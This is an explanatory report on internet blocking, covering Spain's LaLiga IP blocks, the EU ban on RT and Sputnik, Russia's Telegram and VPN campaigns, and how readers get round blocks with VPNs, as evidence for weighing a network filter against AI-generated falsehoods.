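In March 2025, the Barcelona court refused requests from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, to annul its blocking order. LaLiga's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the applicants had not proved, identified or quantified any damage, or asked to present evidence of it. That finding concerned what they had put before the court, and it came more than a year before OONI published its count. Cloudflare replied that the court had failed to address the harm to innocent websites, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s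 Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, reports that the Spanish government accepts that the blocks have hit legitimate sites but regards the blocking as a matter for the courts.

There is little evidence that the blocks reduce piracy. The best comes from a 2024 University of Padua study, described in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*. The researchers compared traffic from networks that Piracy Shield had targeted with legal streams, which they identified by the networks official broadcasters use and by steady traffic that rose during matches. They concluded that the system had "some effectiveness" but didn't measure how much. The suspected pirate traffic still peaked at match times, and its volume sometimes overlapped with that of the legal streams. AGCOM and the Italian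 league have mostly cited the number of addresses and domains blocked, which would also rise if pirates kept moving to new ones.

LaLiga says that piracy of its matches fell by 60% in the 2024/25 season and credits cooperation with technology companies and other competitions. It did not explain how it measured the fall. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* notes that the league had earlier cited a fall of 40%. The blocks began in February 2025, so they covered less than half of that season. OPI's *European Commission* reports that the Commission found piracy largely unchanged across the EU after its 2023 recommendation on live events, though piracy could still have fallen in Spain.

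### Where the Spanish cases stand

No higher Spanish court has ruled on whether the blocks are lawful. Coinerella explains that the providers being sued accepted LaLiga's claim, so nobody entitled to appeal did so. One of them, Movistar, belongs to Telefónica, whose television arm had brought the case. RootedCON then went to the Constitutional Court, which declined on 27 November 2026 to hear the appeal because it lacked "special constitutional significance". Van der Sar, in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*, notes that the court did not consider the merits. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal. The European Court of Human Rights may still be an option.

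The blocks continue, and in November 2026 they reportedly made Movistar's own support forum unreachable. Coinerella expects the order to run until June 2027, when the current broadcasting agreement ends. A parliamentary committee rejected a non-binding motion against address blocking in October 2025. In April 2026 it approved a milder non-binding motion that asks the government to write proportionality into a new law.

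LaLiga and Telefónica have also targeted the tools people use to avoid the blocks. In February 2026 a court in Córdoba ordered NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 streaming sites for users in Spain, without hearing the companies or allowing an appeal, according to ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026). LaLiga later asked the court to fine NordVPN for not complying. On 19 May the court refused, Coinerella reports, because there was a genuine technical dispute and the lists of addresses changed too quickly to implement. The order remains in force. In December, El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026) reported that Proton had complained of 217,081 blocking entries from LaLiga, which included even Proton's logo. LaLiga denied the claim.

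A Spanish court also summoned Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, to appear on 7 April 2026 as a suspect in a criminal investigation into football piracy. Orihuela (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Named Suspect in Spanish Football Rights Case* that the authorities had not filed formal charges.

### Russia against Telegram

Russia's attempt to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018 shows how far a block can spread when its target keeps changing addresses. A Moscow court had ordered the block after Telegram refused to give the security service the means to read users' messages. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, responded by blocking whole ranges of those companies' addresses. Within days its list covered more than 15 million addresses.

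Each time Telegram moved, Roskomnadzor added more harmless addresses to its blocklist. Unrelated shops, games and business services that used the same cloud providers as Telegram stopped working for many Russians, while most Telegram users could still connect. The regulator later withdrew many of the blocks and formally lifted the ban in June 2020.

### Deciding within minutes

A pirated match stream loses most of its value when the match ends, and a viral fake may reach most of its audience within hours. In both cases, a careful review before blocking could finish too late for the block to do much good. Spain and Italy therefore let rightsholders act first and left the people harmed to complain afterwards. This worked badly because in Italy those people often didn't know about the blocks, and in Spain they weren't parties to the case.

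The 30-minute deadline may explain why nobody reviewed the evidence of piracy, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped a block on Google Drive. Italian rightsholders submitted 3,782 tickets in 16 months, 38% of them on Sundays. That is about 20 tickets on an average Sunday, or roughly 290 addresses and domains if those tickets were of typical size. Software could check within seconds whether an address belongs to Cloudflare or a domain belongs to Google.

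Filtering AI-generated falsehoods would require a much harder judgment. A league recognizes its own matches and knows the kick-off times weeks ahead. No one could prepare in the same way for a faked video of an explosion, and confirming that it was fake might take hours. The block would also have no obvious end, since a false story can return months later. Like Italy's blocks, it could outlast the material it was meant to stop.

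In other respects, falsehoods may be easier to block than pirated football streams. Providers can usually block a propaganda site by name, and a platform can delete a false post, so a government would seldom need to block shared addresses. People who want a free match will look for another stream when one fails, but someone who would have come across a fake by chance may never notice that it is missing. An incomplete block could therefore reduce the audience for a falsehood more than it reduces piracy.

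## What happened when the EU blocked outlets for propaganda?

The EU's ban on Russian state media is the closest thing to a democratic test of blocking falsehoods at the network level. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU, suspended broadcasting in the EU by the state-controlled outlets RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik. The ban took effect the next day. It covers television, apps and video platforms, and requires internet providers to block the outlets' websites.

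The Council judged the publishers rather than their individual stories. It called both outlets "essential and instrumental" in supporting the invasion, and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, spoke of "turning off the tap". Providers don't have to decide whether an article is false or AI-generated. The ban therefore tests how well they carry out the Council's decision, and whether blocking the outlets changes anything.

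Blocking a publisher also removes material that nobody objected to. For *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026) collected every tweet that RT, Sputnik and their subsidiaries posted between 22 February and 15 March 2022. A language model classed about 18% of them as covering the war with a pro-Russian slant. If the Council had wanted to remove only those tweets, banning the accounts would have had a precision of about 18%. Some of the slanted tweets may also have been true.

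The Council has since expanded the list in six more rounds. By February 2025 it included 32 outlets, counting RT's language editions separately. They range from the television channel Rossiya 1 and the news agency RIA Novosti to small sites such as Oriental Review.

### The court rulings

RT's French arm asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban, but on 27 July 2022 the court upheld it as a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression, citing in support a UN human rights treaty's prohibition of "propaganda for war". *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports the legal scholar Baade's view that this prohibition can justify the ban on RT and Sputnik but would not readily extend to other outlets. Most AI-generated falsehoods, such as fake cancer cures, have nothing to do with war.

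Three Dutch internet providers, A2B Connect, BIT and Freedom Internet, brought a second case before the same court and lost on 26 March 2025. *Gerecht EU 26 maart 2025* (Hins, 2025) reproduces the judgment. In *Russische websites geblokkeerd door Freedom* (2026), Freedom Internet says that any restriction on internet traffic should be precise and effective, and that this one is neither.

### A list of outlets but no list of domains

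The Council's decisions name outlets but not their domains. National regulators and the providers themselves had to work out which domains to block.

A few days after the ban, the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), told providers they could block five RT outlets and Sputnik, according to NL Times' *Internet providers block access to six Russian media sites* (2022). The media law newsletter IRIS Merlin quotes ACM as saying that "at least" five web addresses fell under the sanctions. Finland's regulator, Traficom (2024), drew up its own list of sites that operators "should at least be allowed to block".

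The words "at least" left providers with a legal problem. EU net neutrality rules require them to treat all traffic equally, so blocking a site without good reason is an offence, but failing to block a sanctioned site can be a crime. ACM supervises only the net neutrality rules, and in 2022 it promised not to enforce them against providers that blocked the Russian outlets. Dutch prosecutors, who handle breaches of the sanctions, made no similar promise to providers that failed to block them. Providers therefore faced more legal risk from blocking too little than from blocking too much.

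### How much got through

Providers began blocking RT's main site, rt.com, quickly. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Müller and colleagues, 2024) combined tests by OONI's volunteers with DNS lookups from RIPE Atlas probes. OONI's summary of the study, *Internet sanctions on Russian media*, reports that of the places where volunteers ever detected a block on rt.com, 54% had one within a month and 77% within three months. These percentages exclude networks that never blocked the site.

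Providers were much less thorough with outlets that the Council added later and with new domains for old outlets. The table shows the share of lookups that still returned a true answer in September 2023, counting only probes that used their own provider's DNS resolver.

| Country | rt.com (banned March 2022) | ntv.ru (banned December 2022) | sputnikglobe.com (Sputnik's new domain from April 2023) |
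|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Austria | 7% | 4% | 100% |
| Germany | 25% | 29% | 99% |
| France | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Netherlands | 5% | 98% | 100% |
| Spain | 34% | 95% | 100% |
| Sweden | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sputnik escaped most of the blocks by moving from sputniknews.com to sputnikglobe.com. Five months later, Finland and Slovenia were the only EU countries in the full table where providers blocked most lookups of the new domain.

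The share of all probes that received at least one false answer fell from 45% for outlets in the first round of sanctions to 19% for the second and 17% for the fourth. This decline is more useful than the 45% itself, which seems low given that providers blocked most lookups of rt.com in every EU country in the table except Sweden. The 45% probably includes the many probes in places such as Switzerland and the United States, where no EU rule applied.

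Nearly all providers blocked the outlets by returning false DNS answers. Kristoff and colleagues suggest that the risk of overblocking deterred them from blocking by IP address, as Spain does for football. The few blocks by IP address were the most complete. A company that protects websites from attack apparently blocked visitors from most of the EU from two Sputnik sites it hosted, so this blocking happened at the site's end of the connection, not at the reader's provider.

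Most readers who ran into a block got no explanation. OONI's volunteers detected blocking in 125 places, but only 32 showed a notice, and some of those notices were generic and also used for pirate sites. German providers mostly replied that the domain didn't exist.

Two years later, the gaps were still wide. For *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested 58 domains belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets. It looked up each domain through the three largest internet providers in each of Germany, France, Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and found a block in 247 of the 1,044 combinations of domain and provider (24%).

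German providers each blocked between 25 and 33 of the 58 domains and French ones between 14 and 28. One Italian provider blocked more than two-thirds, while the other two blocked none. Slovakia, whose temporary power to block pro-Russian sites had lapsed in 2022, blocked none either. Nine of the 18 providers blocked rt.com. Only one blocked sputnikglobe.com, more than two years after Sputnik had moved to that domain.

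The audit probably makes the providers look somewhat worse than they were. ISD compiled its own sample of domains because no official list exists, so some of the 58 may never have appeared on a national blocklist. The analysts also sent only one lookup for each combination, and a DNS test can't detect other kinds of blocks. But even when a provider misses a domain because nobody told it to block it, readers can still reach the site.

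Even a working block didn't stop every customer. The analysts sent five lookups for lenta.ru, a sanctioned news site, through a German provider without specifying a resolver. The provider's own resolvers handled three and blocked them. A resolver belonging to a Russian internet company answered the other two correctly.

Blocking also seems to have had little influence on which countries the outlets' readers came from. Using estimates from the traffic analysis company Semrush, ISD found that five of the domains each had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, where providers blocked the most. None had more than 30,000 from Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing. But Germany has more people, and RT publishes in German and not in Italian. The estimates also don't show how many Germans would have visited without the blocks, or whether those who did visit had bypassed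 them.

### RT's mirror sites

Within months of the ban, RT's content appeared on mirror sites, which are copies of a website under another domain. Kristoff and colleagues tested two mirrors of RT's Spanish edition and nine of its German one. Most providers in Germany and Austria blocked the German mirrors. Austrian providers also blocked the Spanish mirrors, but Spanish providers did not.

Regulators' lists could leave gaps. The German list included test.rtde.live but not rtde.live, so German providers blocked the first but not the second.

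RT and Sputnik also advertised their new addresses. *Catch Me If EU Can*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, examined every link that the outlets' official accounts on X and Telegram posted in 2024 in seven languages, and found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts. Many more of these links were in German, Spanish, English and French than in Arabic, Serbian or Portuguese, whose main audiences live where RT is legal. At least 34 of the Telegram channels belonged to individual RT Arabic journalists. Some of the podcasts, available on Apple and Spotify, mention Sputnik only in the presenter's introduction.

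In 2026 the EU extended the ban to sites that mirror a banned outlet, as part of its 20th package of sanctions, according to EEAS, its diplomatic service. The aim is to tackle attempts to get round the ban, according to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP concerning restrictive measures* (2026). A site now counts as a mirror if its content is essentially identical to a banned outlet's or if it sends readers to that content. This gives providers a legal basis for blocking a copy that no regulator has listed yet, but they still have to find it and judge its content to know that it is a copy.

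### How Weibo came to be blocked as Russian propaganda

Dutch providers asked their government for a list of domains to block but did not receive one. Their trade association, NLconnect, therefore merged the lists that regulators in Germany, Austria, Estonia, Finland and Lithuania had published, and released the combined list of 796 domains in December 2025. NLconnect had not checked any of the domains, and it warned that the list might overblock.

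Van der Sar examined the list's entries in *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires*. Besides rt.com and sputnikglobe.com, it included Weibo, a Chinese social network with hundreds of millions of daily users, and the Indian networks ShareChat and Koo. It also included the radio portal Streema, the American media aggregator Viaway and several services that sell pirated television. Ziggo, one of the largest Dutch providers, was already using the list, so its customers had lost access to all of these, though hardly anyone in the Netherlands seems to have noticed.

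Most of the odd entries came from Lithuania. The Lithuanian regulator's file mixed sanctioned sites with sites blocked for other reasons, including many torrent sites, and its sanctions web page also listed pirate sites and social networks. The regulator did not immediately answer Van der Sar's question about ShareChat. The most likely explanation is that a banned outlet had an account on these networks, as RT or Sputnik did on Koo, and Lithuania blocked the whole network to remove it. Streema carried some banned Russian stations.

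NLconnect's method made such errors more likely, because a mistake on any one country's list carries over to the merged list. Genuine targets such as rt.com appear on several lists but count only once in the merged one. If NLconnect had kept only domains listed by at least two regulators, it would probably have dropped much of what only Lithuania had added. It would also have missed some real mirrors that only one country had found, and its members risked prosecution for missing those.

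Van der Sar argues that the right way to block a propaganda account on a social network is to block the account's web address rather than the whole domain. Internet providers can't do that on an HTTPS site, so Dutch providers had to block all of ShareChat or none of it.

The Netherlands got an official list eight months later, on 26 August 2026, when ACM's *Praktische lijst met websites van gesanctioneerde (media)entiteiten* (2026) named 210 domains. ACM drew on lists from the German, Finnish and Austrian regulators and a Danish trade body, all compiled specifically for the sanctions, and left out Lithuania's and Estonia's lists. ACM's list does not include Weibo, ShareChat, Koo or Streema.

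If all 210 domains were also among NLconnect's 796, then the regulator did not endorse the other 586, or 74% of the 796. Those 586 were not necessarily mistakes, because ACM's guideline describes its list as incomplete. The guideline says that websites start and stop too easily for anyone to list every mirror, and that providers must still look for new ones while taking care not to overblock. For example, 18 of the listed domains begin with "rtde.", from rtde.agency to rtde.xyz.

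The new list also has weaknesses. The only reason given for any entry is that the domain comes from a similar list in another member state. The list still includes some general television portals, such as glaz.tv and wwitv.com. But anyone can now report a wrong entry to ACM, which will review the list at least once a year.

Germany's experience suggests that such corrections work, though slowly. After two streaming portals dropped the sanctioned channels, the German regulator took the portals off its list, but Kristoff and colleagues found that some providers kept blocking them for a few months.

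ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar Woo-verzoek* (2026) limits what the public can learn about the earlier period. The regulator found 102 documents about NLconnect's list and the DNS blocks, but in June 2026 it refused to release any of them, citing its duty of confidentiality and officials' need to confer freely.

### Did people post less propaganda?

Even a leaky ban might reduce the amount of propaganda that people pass on. The best evidence is from Twitter (now X), where Caesmann and colleagues studied 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in seven countries. The ban applied in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy, but not in Britain or Switzerland, where Twitter still showed RT and Sputnik. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to sort the tweets into pro-Russian, neutral and anti-Russian. A tweet counted as pro-Russian if it supported, justified or aligned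 with Russia's interests in the war, whether or not it was true.

A plain comparison of EU users before and after the ban would also pick up everything else that changed in the first weeks of the war. The researchers therefore used a triple-difference design. They picked out the "connected" users, the 6.2% who had interacted with the two outlets or with somebody who had, and calculated:

effect = (change among connected EU users − change among other EU users) − (change among connected non-EU users − change among other non-EU users)

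An event that affected everyone in the EU alike, such as the arrival of Ukrainian refugees, cancels out within the first bracket, while one that affected RT's followers everywhere, such as a new story from Moscow, cancels out between the two brackets.

By this measure, connected EU users posted 21.7% less pro-Russian material after the ban. A simpler comparison of all EU users with all non-EU users showed a fall of 13.6%, while the EU users' total tweets about the war fell by 6.7%. The simpler comparison is less reliable, because anything that turned EU opinion in particular against Russia would contribute to the fall. However, the fall was about 22% among users close to the outlets and about 8%, barely distinguishable from zero, among those further away, which is evidence against a general shift in EU opinion as the explanation.

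Very little of the decline came from people no longer linking to RT. Direct citations of the outlets fell by about 68%, but only a handful of users had made them. Posts that never mentioned the outlets fell by 13.1%, and EU users wrote 17% less about the five topics that RT and Sputnik were pushing each day. Caesmann and colleagues conclude that the outlets had set the agenda for other pro-Russian users, who now had to find their own material. People who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban cut their output by 14.5% instead of making up for the missing content.

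Comparing the EU with Britain and Switzerland may overstate the ban's effect. Mentions of RT and Sputnik rose by about a third in those two countries, perhaps because the outlets put more effort into places where they could still operate. If that led their British and Swiss followers to post more, part of the measured gap is a rise outside the EU rather than a fall inside it.

The study also covers only two weeks after the ban. Britain banned the same outlets on 18 March 2022, which removed most of the comparison group, and Twitter later ended free access for researchers. The 2024 version covers the same two weeks but has a more pessimistic conclusion. Average slant fell 63.1% among people who had interacted directly with the outlets, but returned to its old level within two weeks. The most active pro-Russian users seemed unaffected, and a few may have posted more.

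The two versions differ in several ways that could explain this. The earlier one used only English tweets and scored each by how closely its wording matched that of Russian or Ukrainian officials. The later one covers more languages, counts more people as connected and has the stronger design. Its finding of a fall therefore deserves more weight, though how long the fall lasted is still unclear.

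A longer study of Facebook gives some reason to think the effect could last. Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war*, followed 492 public groups in nine western European countries for three months before and three months after the ban. The groups regularly shared conspiracy theories and far-right or anti-vaccine material, so their members were among the people most likely to want RT. Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply and stayed rare. Links to 185 other pro-Russian addresses didn't replace them.

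Some of the material still reached the groups through Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels that members linked to most, the number spreading Russian claims about the war roughly doubled from seven. Santos Okholm and colleagues consider this increase small compared with the drop in links to RT and Sputnik, and the pro-Russian channels got fewer links than the average channel.

YouTube's ban had similarly mixed effects. On 11 March 2022 it announced a worldwide block on Russian state media. Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, collected 12.3 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Comments on the banned channels fell from 12,517 a day in the ten days before the block to 23 a day in the ten days after it. Comments on pro-Kremlin channels that YouTube had not blocked rose from 1,199 a day to 2,513.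 People who had commented on the banned channels more than doubled their comments on these unblocked channels.

The rise of 1,314 comments a day is about a tenth of what the banned channels lost. This is only a rough guide to how much of the audience moved, because the baseline for the surviving channels predates the invasion and the war itself may have drawn in more viewers. The researchers sampled ten of those channels, counted comments rather than views, and did not try to estimate the net effect. The extra comments faded after two or three weeks, probably because the channels were posting fewer videos. Many of the commenters seem to have looked for a substitute, but the substitutes probably did not make up for the loss.

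### How much of this did the network do?

All three results come from platforms that enforced the ban themselves. Twitter hid the outlets' accounts from users in the EU, and it used IP addresses, wireless networks and phone masts to determine location, so a simple VPN wasn't enough to get round the ban. Facebook restricted links to the outlets, though unevenly, and YouTube removed their channels. An internet provider that returns a false DNS answer for rt.com doesn't block an RT video on YouTube or a tweet that repeats RT's story.

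The timing also suggests that the platforms' restrictions caused most of the fall. The Twitter study ended two weeks after the ban began, and Twitter's own restriction was in force in every EU country during those two weeks. A month after the ban began, OONI's volunteers had detected blocks in only 54% of the places where they would eventually find them, and Swedish providers were still letting rt.com through in September 2023. Provider blocking may have added something, since a reader who can't open an article is less likely to share it, but it can't account for most of a fall that appeared so soon.

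Nobody appears to have separated the effect of DNS blocking by internet providers from that of platform restrictions. Comparing Sweden with Finland would be one way to do this, because Swedes faced the same platform restrictions as Finns but almost no DNS blocking. If pro-Russian posting fell as much in Sweden as in Finland, DNS blocking probably contributed little. Kristoff and colleagues have no doubt that the sanctions reduced traffic to the outlets, but they measured blocks, not visits. The closest evidence on access blocking is from Ukraine's earlier ban on the Russian social network VKontakte, which greatly reduced Ukrainians' activity there but did not end it.

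### What people thought of the ban

A ban can also affect how people see the government that imposes it. In 2025 Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told a random half about the ban on RT and Sputnik. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media slightly lower, by 0.09 standard deviations. With a difference that size, if 50% of the people who weren't told rated the EU above a certain level, about 46% of those who were told would.

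The evidence for this drop is weak. The drop is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in up to one survey in ten. The reaction was concentrated among self-described centrists, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The survey took place three years after the event, when opinions had had time to settle, and it concerned a wartime ban on two foreign outlets. A filter that mistakenly blocked Weibo or a domestic newspaper might well provoke a stronger reaction.

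## How do readers and publishers get round blocks?

Readers could easily evade the EU's ban on RT by using a VPN or changing DNS resolver, and RT could publish under another domain. But an imperfect block may still work if few people bother to get past it. In some places, a small inconvenience made most people use the blocked service much less, though in others a sudden block led millions of people to learn how to evade censorship.

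### Small obstacles

In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network that was one of the most popular websites in Ukraine. The government wanted to limit Russian propaganda and surveillance during the war with Russian-backed separatists. People could still legally use a VPN to reach the site.

Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, compared users in Crimea, where the ban did not apply, with users living up to 50 kilometres north of the Crimean border, where it did. Posting trends in the two groups were similar before the ban, so posting in Crimea is a guide to what would have happened without it. A month after the ban, at least 90% of the users north of the border were still logging on, most likely through VPNs, but they posted far less.

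After the ban, users with strong ties to Russia cut their posting as much as pro-Ukrainian users did. In a post for The Journal of Politics (2021), Golovchenko attributes this to convenience. A VPN added a few seconds to each login, which seems to have mattered more than users' politics. But Golovchenko counted posts, and users who posted nothing may still have read Russian propaganda, so the ban may have reduced exposure less than it reduced posting.

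Ukrainian analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre followed more than 300,000 VKontakte profiles for a year after Ukraine banned the network. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* reports that posts fell from 101,000 a day to an average of 38,000, and by about another 10,000 from April 2018. Searches for Facebook and Telegram jumped as people left. But only 39 of the 467 accounts that had been posting ideological material quit, compared with about two-thirds of private personal accounts. Ideological users had an average of 197 friends before the ban and 501 after it.

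This differs from Golovchenko's finding that pro-Russian users reacted like everyone else, but the two studies looked at different people. Golovchenko's pro-Russian users had political or social ties to Russia, while the 467 accounts belonged to people or groups already campaigning on the site. The analysts also found that posts became more pro-Russian overall. Part of that change probably came from Russian-controlled territories, where the ban did not apply. These territories' share of the sampled profiles rose from 8.4% to 15.4%.

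In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) offered university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall and recorded which foreign sites they opened. Nearly half of the students offered the tool never used it, and without further encouragement fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. Their draft describes 1,800 students, including a control group, while a summary of the published version by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, gives about 1,400 (*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*).

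Some students also received four months of newsletters about foreign news sites and quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the New York Times in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid for access when the free tool ended. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what the blocked sites offered, and that fear of the government probably had not kept them away.

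They also simulated what would happen if far more students had the tool. Without encouragement, censored news would still not reach most of them, partly because students passed on little of what they read. If everyone were encouraged, it would reach nearly all of them.

The experiment concerned sites that China had blocked for years, so few students had ever read them regularly. It provides little evidence of what people do when a service they use every day is blocked.

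### A block that taught people to use VPNs

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite evidence that the block increased demand for evasion tools, which people then used to visit Twitter and other banned sites for the first time.

When China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting to it from the mainland fell from 6,368 a day to 3,376 in a sample of location-tagged posts. The remaining 53% were getting past the firewall. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in one day. On Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, the rate of new sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600%.

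Few of the newcomers were looking for politics. Almost 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to people in entertainment, the arts or sport. Yet by their second day on Twitter they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many people from the week after the block tweeted about it as normal sign-up numbers would predict. About six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was about half as likely as a typical user to tweet about his death.

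A frightening event can lead more people to get round existing blocks, even without a new one. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the number of people tweeting from China with a location tag rose by up to 40% after the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020, and stayed about 10% higher. Twitter was blocked in China, as was Chinese-language Wikipedia, whose daily views rose from 12.8 million in December 2019 to 14.7 million in the spring. Readers also visited Wikipedia pages about censored history and politics unrelated to the virus. Chang and colleagues saw no similar spread to unrelated political topics on the German, Italian, Persian or Russian Wikipedias, which were uncensored in the countries they compared.

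People in China looked for outside news when official sources were slow and the danger was unclear. A government would also be most tempted to filter false reports at such a time, so it could add blocks just when readers are most willing to evade them.

### Habit, substitutes and visibility

The findings from Ukraine and China conflict less than they seem to. Both blocks reduced activity on the blocked service, and in both countries more than half of its users kept some access. But a VPN gave users in Ukraine access to only a handful of Russian websites, while in China it gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and many foreign newspapers. A new block is therefore more likely to backfire in a country that already blocks a lot.

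Habit and the availability of substitutes also affect whether people get round a block. The Chinese users who persisted with Instagram had been getting more likes and comments than those who gave up, while Chen and Yang's students had no existing habit to maintain. Golovchenko argues that a ban can work if it actually slows access, if the banned service is already well known and if users can switch to something similar. Ukrainians could switch to Facebook, but Instagram had no close Chinese equivalent.

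People respond to blocks they notice. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, so users did not lose it all at once. A reader who takes a block for a technical fault has less reason to look for a way round it. But that reader also has no reason to report a mistaken block, so a government that hides its blocks to discourage evasion will hear about fewer of its errors.

On this evidence, a very accurate filter for AI-generated falsehoods would provoke little evasion, because hardly anyone is attached to a particular fake. A filter that overblocks would provoke much more. If it cut off a large platform to remove a few posts, people would lose something they use daily and can't easily replace.

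Evasion would then make the filter less effective against falsehoods. Suppose it catches 95% of them on ordinary connections, but wrongful blocks lead 30% of readers to keep a VPN on all the time. If those people read much the same things as everyone else, the filter catches only 66.5% of the falsehoods opened overall. Its precision doesn't improve, because a VPN hides harmless items from the filter along with false ones.

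Wrong blocks would still affect people who don't use VPNs. After Ukraine's ban, the average age of VKontakte users in the area the ban covered dropped by 1.7 years, and the analysts thought older people might have known less about VPNs.

### What counts of VPN users show

On 25 July 2025 Britain began requiring websites to check users' ages before showing pornography and some other material. The websites make these checks, not the internet providers, but a VPN can get round them because the websites identify British visitors by IP address. *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (TechRadar, 2025) reports that Proton, a VPN provider, said its hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%.

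A percentage like this means little without the starting number. Sign-ups could have risen from 100 an hour to 1,500, or from 10,000 to 150,000. Some new customers may have switched from another VPN, and others may have used the service only once. Sign-ups also don't measure how much people use a VPN or which sites they visit with it.

Counts of active users are better, but they can disagree. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, first reported that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million and fallen back to 900,000 by November. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* attributes the 1.5 million to the analytics company Apptopia. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) uses estimates from Similarweb and finds 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the checks, with no return to the old level. So use fairly clearly rose, but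 it is less clear by how much and for how long.

Neither count shows who the new users were or what they wanted. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the government commissioned, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. About 26% had used a VPN, most often to keep their activity private, and 22% of those users said they wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Around 10% of all the children said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, compared with 24% who had pretended to be someone else. More than half had deliberately chosen a site, app or game to avoid a check.

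The best measurement of what people do after a block comes from the United States, where 25 states have passed age-check laws for pornography sites since 2023. In response, Pornhub blocked everyone in most of those states, while its two largest competitors ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. The tracking software runs on people's own devices, so it records visits made through a VPN.

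Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped. The blocks therefore reduced time on the blocked sites by about 40% but total time on adult sites by only 10%.

Search data are less useful. Lang, Listyg and colleagues, in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, searches for a non-complying site had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs had risen by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. Google also infers location from IP addresses, so the state's figures may leave out VPN users, which would exaggerate the fall in searches for the complying site.

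Brown and colleagues could not see visits in private browsing mode, and their panel was entirely adult and mostly on desktop computers. Pornography is an entrenched habit for many people, so the 60% of blocked hours that continued through VPNs is probably nearer the upper end of the share that a filter for falsehoods would push to VPNs.

### Russia's campaign against VPNs

Russia has repeatedly added popular services to its blocklist and then tried to stop people from evading the blocks. The journalist Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* that when systematic blocking began in 2012, officials expected only a determined few to get round it. They were roughly right until 2022, when the government began restricting platforms that millions of people used, including Instagram and Facebook.

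In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Russian Field, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 said they used VPNs. Russians downloaded VPN apps more than 9 million times in March. Those downloads may reflect blocking as much as demand, since people whose VPNs stop working will download others.

In March 2022, the University of Copenhagen's *Ukraine fights Russian propaganda with censorship* quoted Golovchenko's prediction that a Russian ban on Facebook would probably succeed from the government's point of view. Kolomychenko writes that Instagram and YouTube are still among Russia's most popular sites after years of blocking, but doesn't mention Facebook. Golovchenko may have been right, because Russians could easily move to VKontakte. Instagram and YouTube were probably harder to replace.

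In 2025 the Russian government told its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to reach 92% effectiveness in blocking VPNs by 2030 and committed several billion rubles a year. Kolomychenko calls the goal vague. If it meant blocking 92% of VPN services, users could all move to the remaining 8%. If it meant stopping 92% of connection attempts, and each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of getting through.

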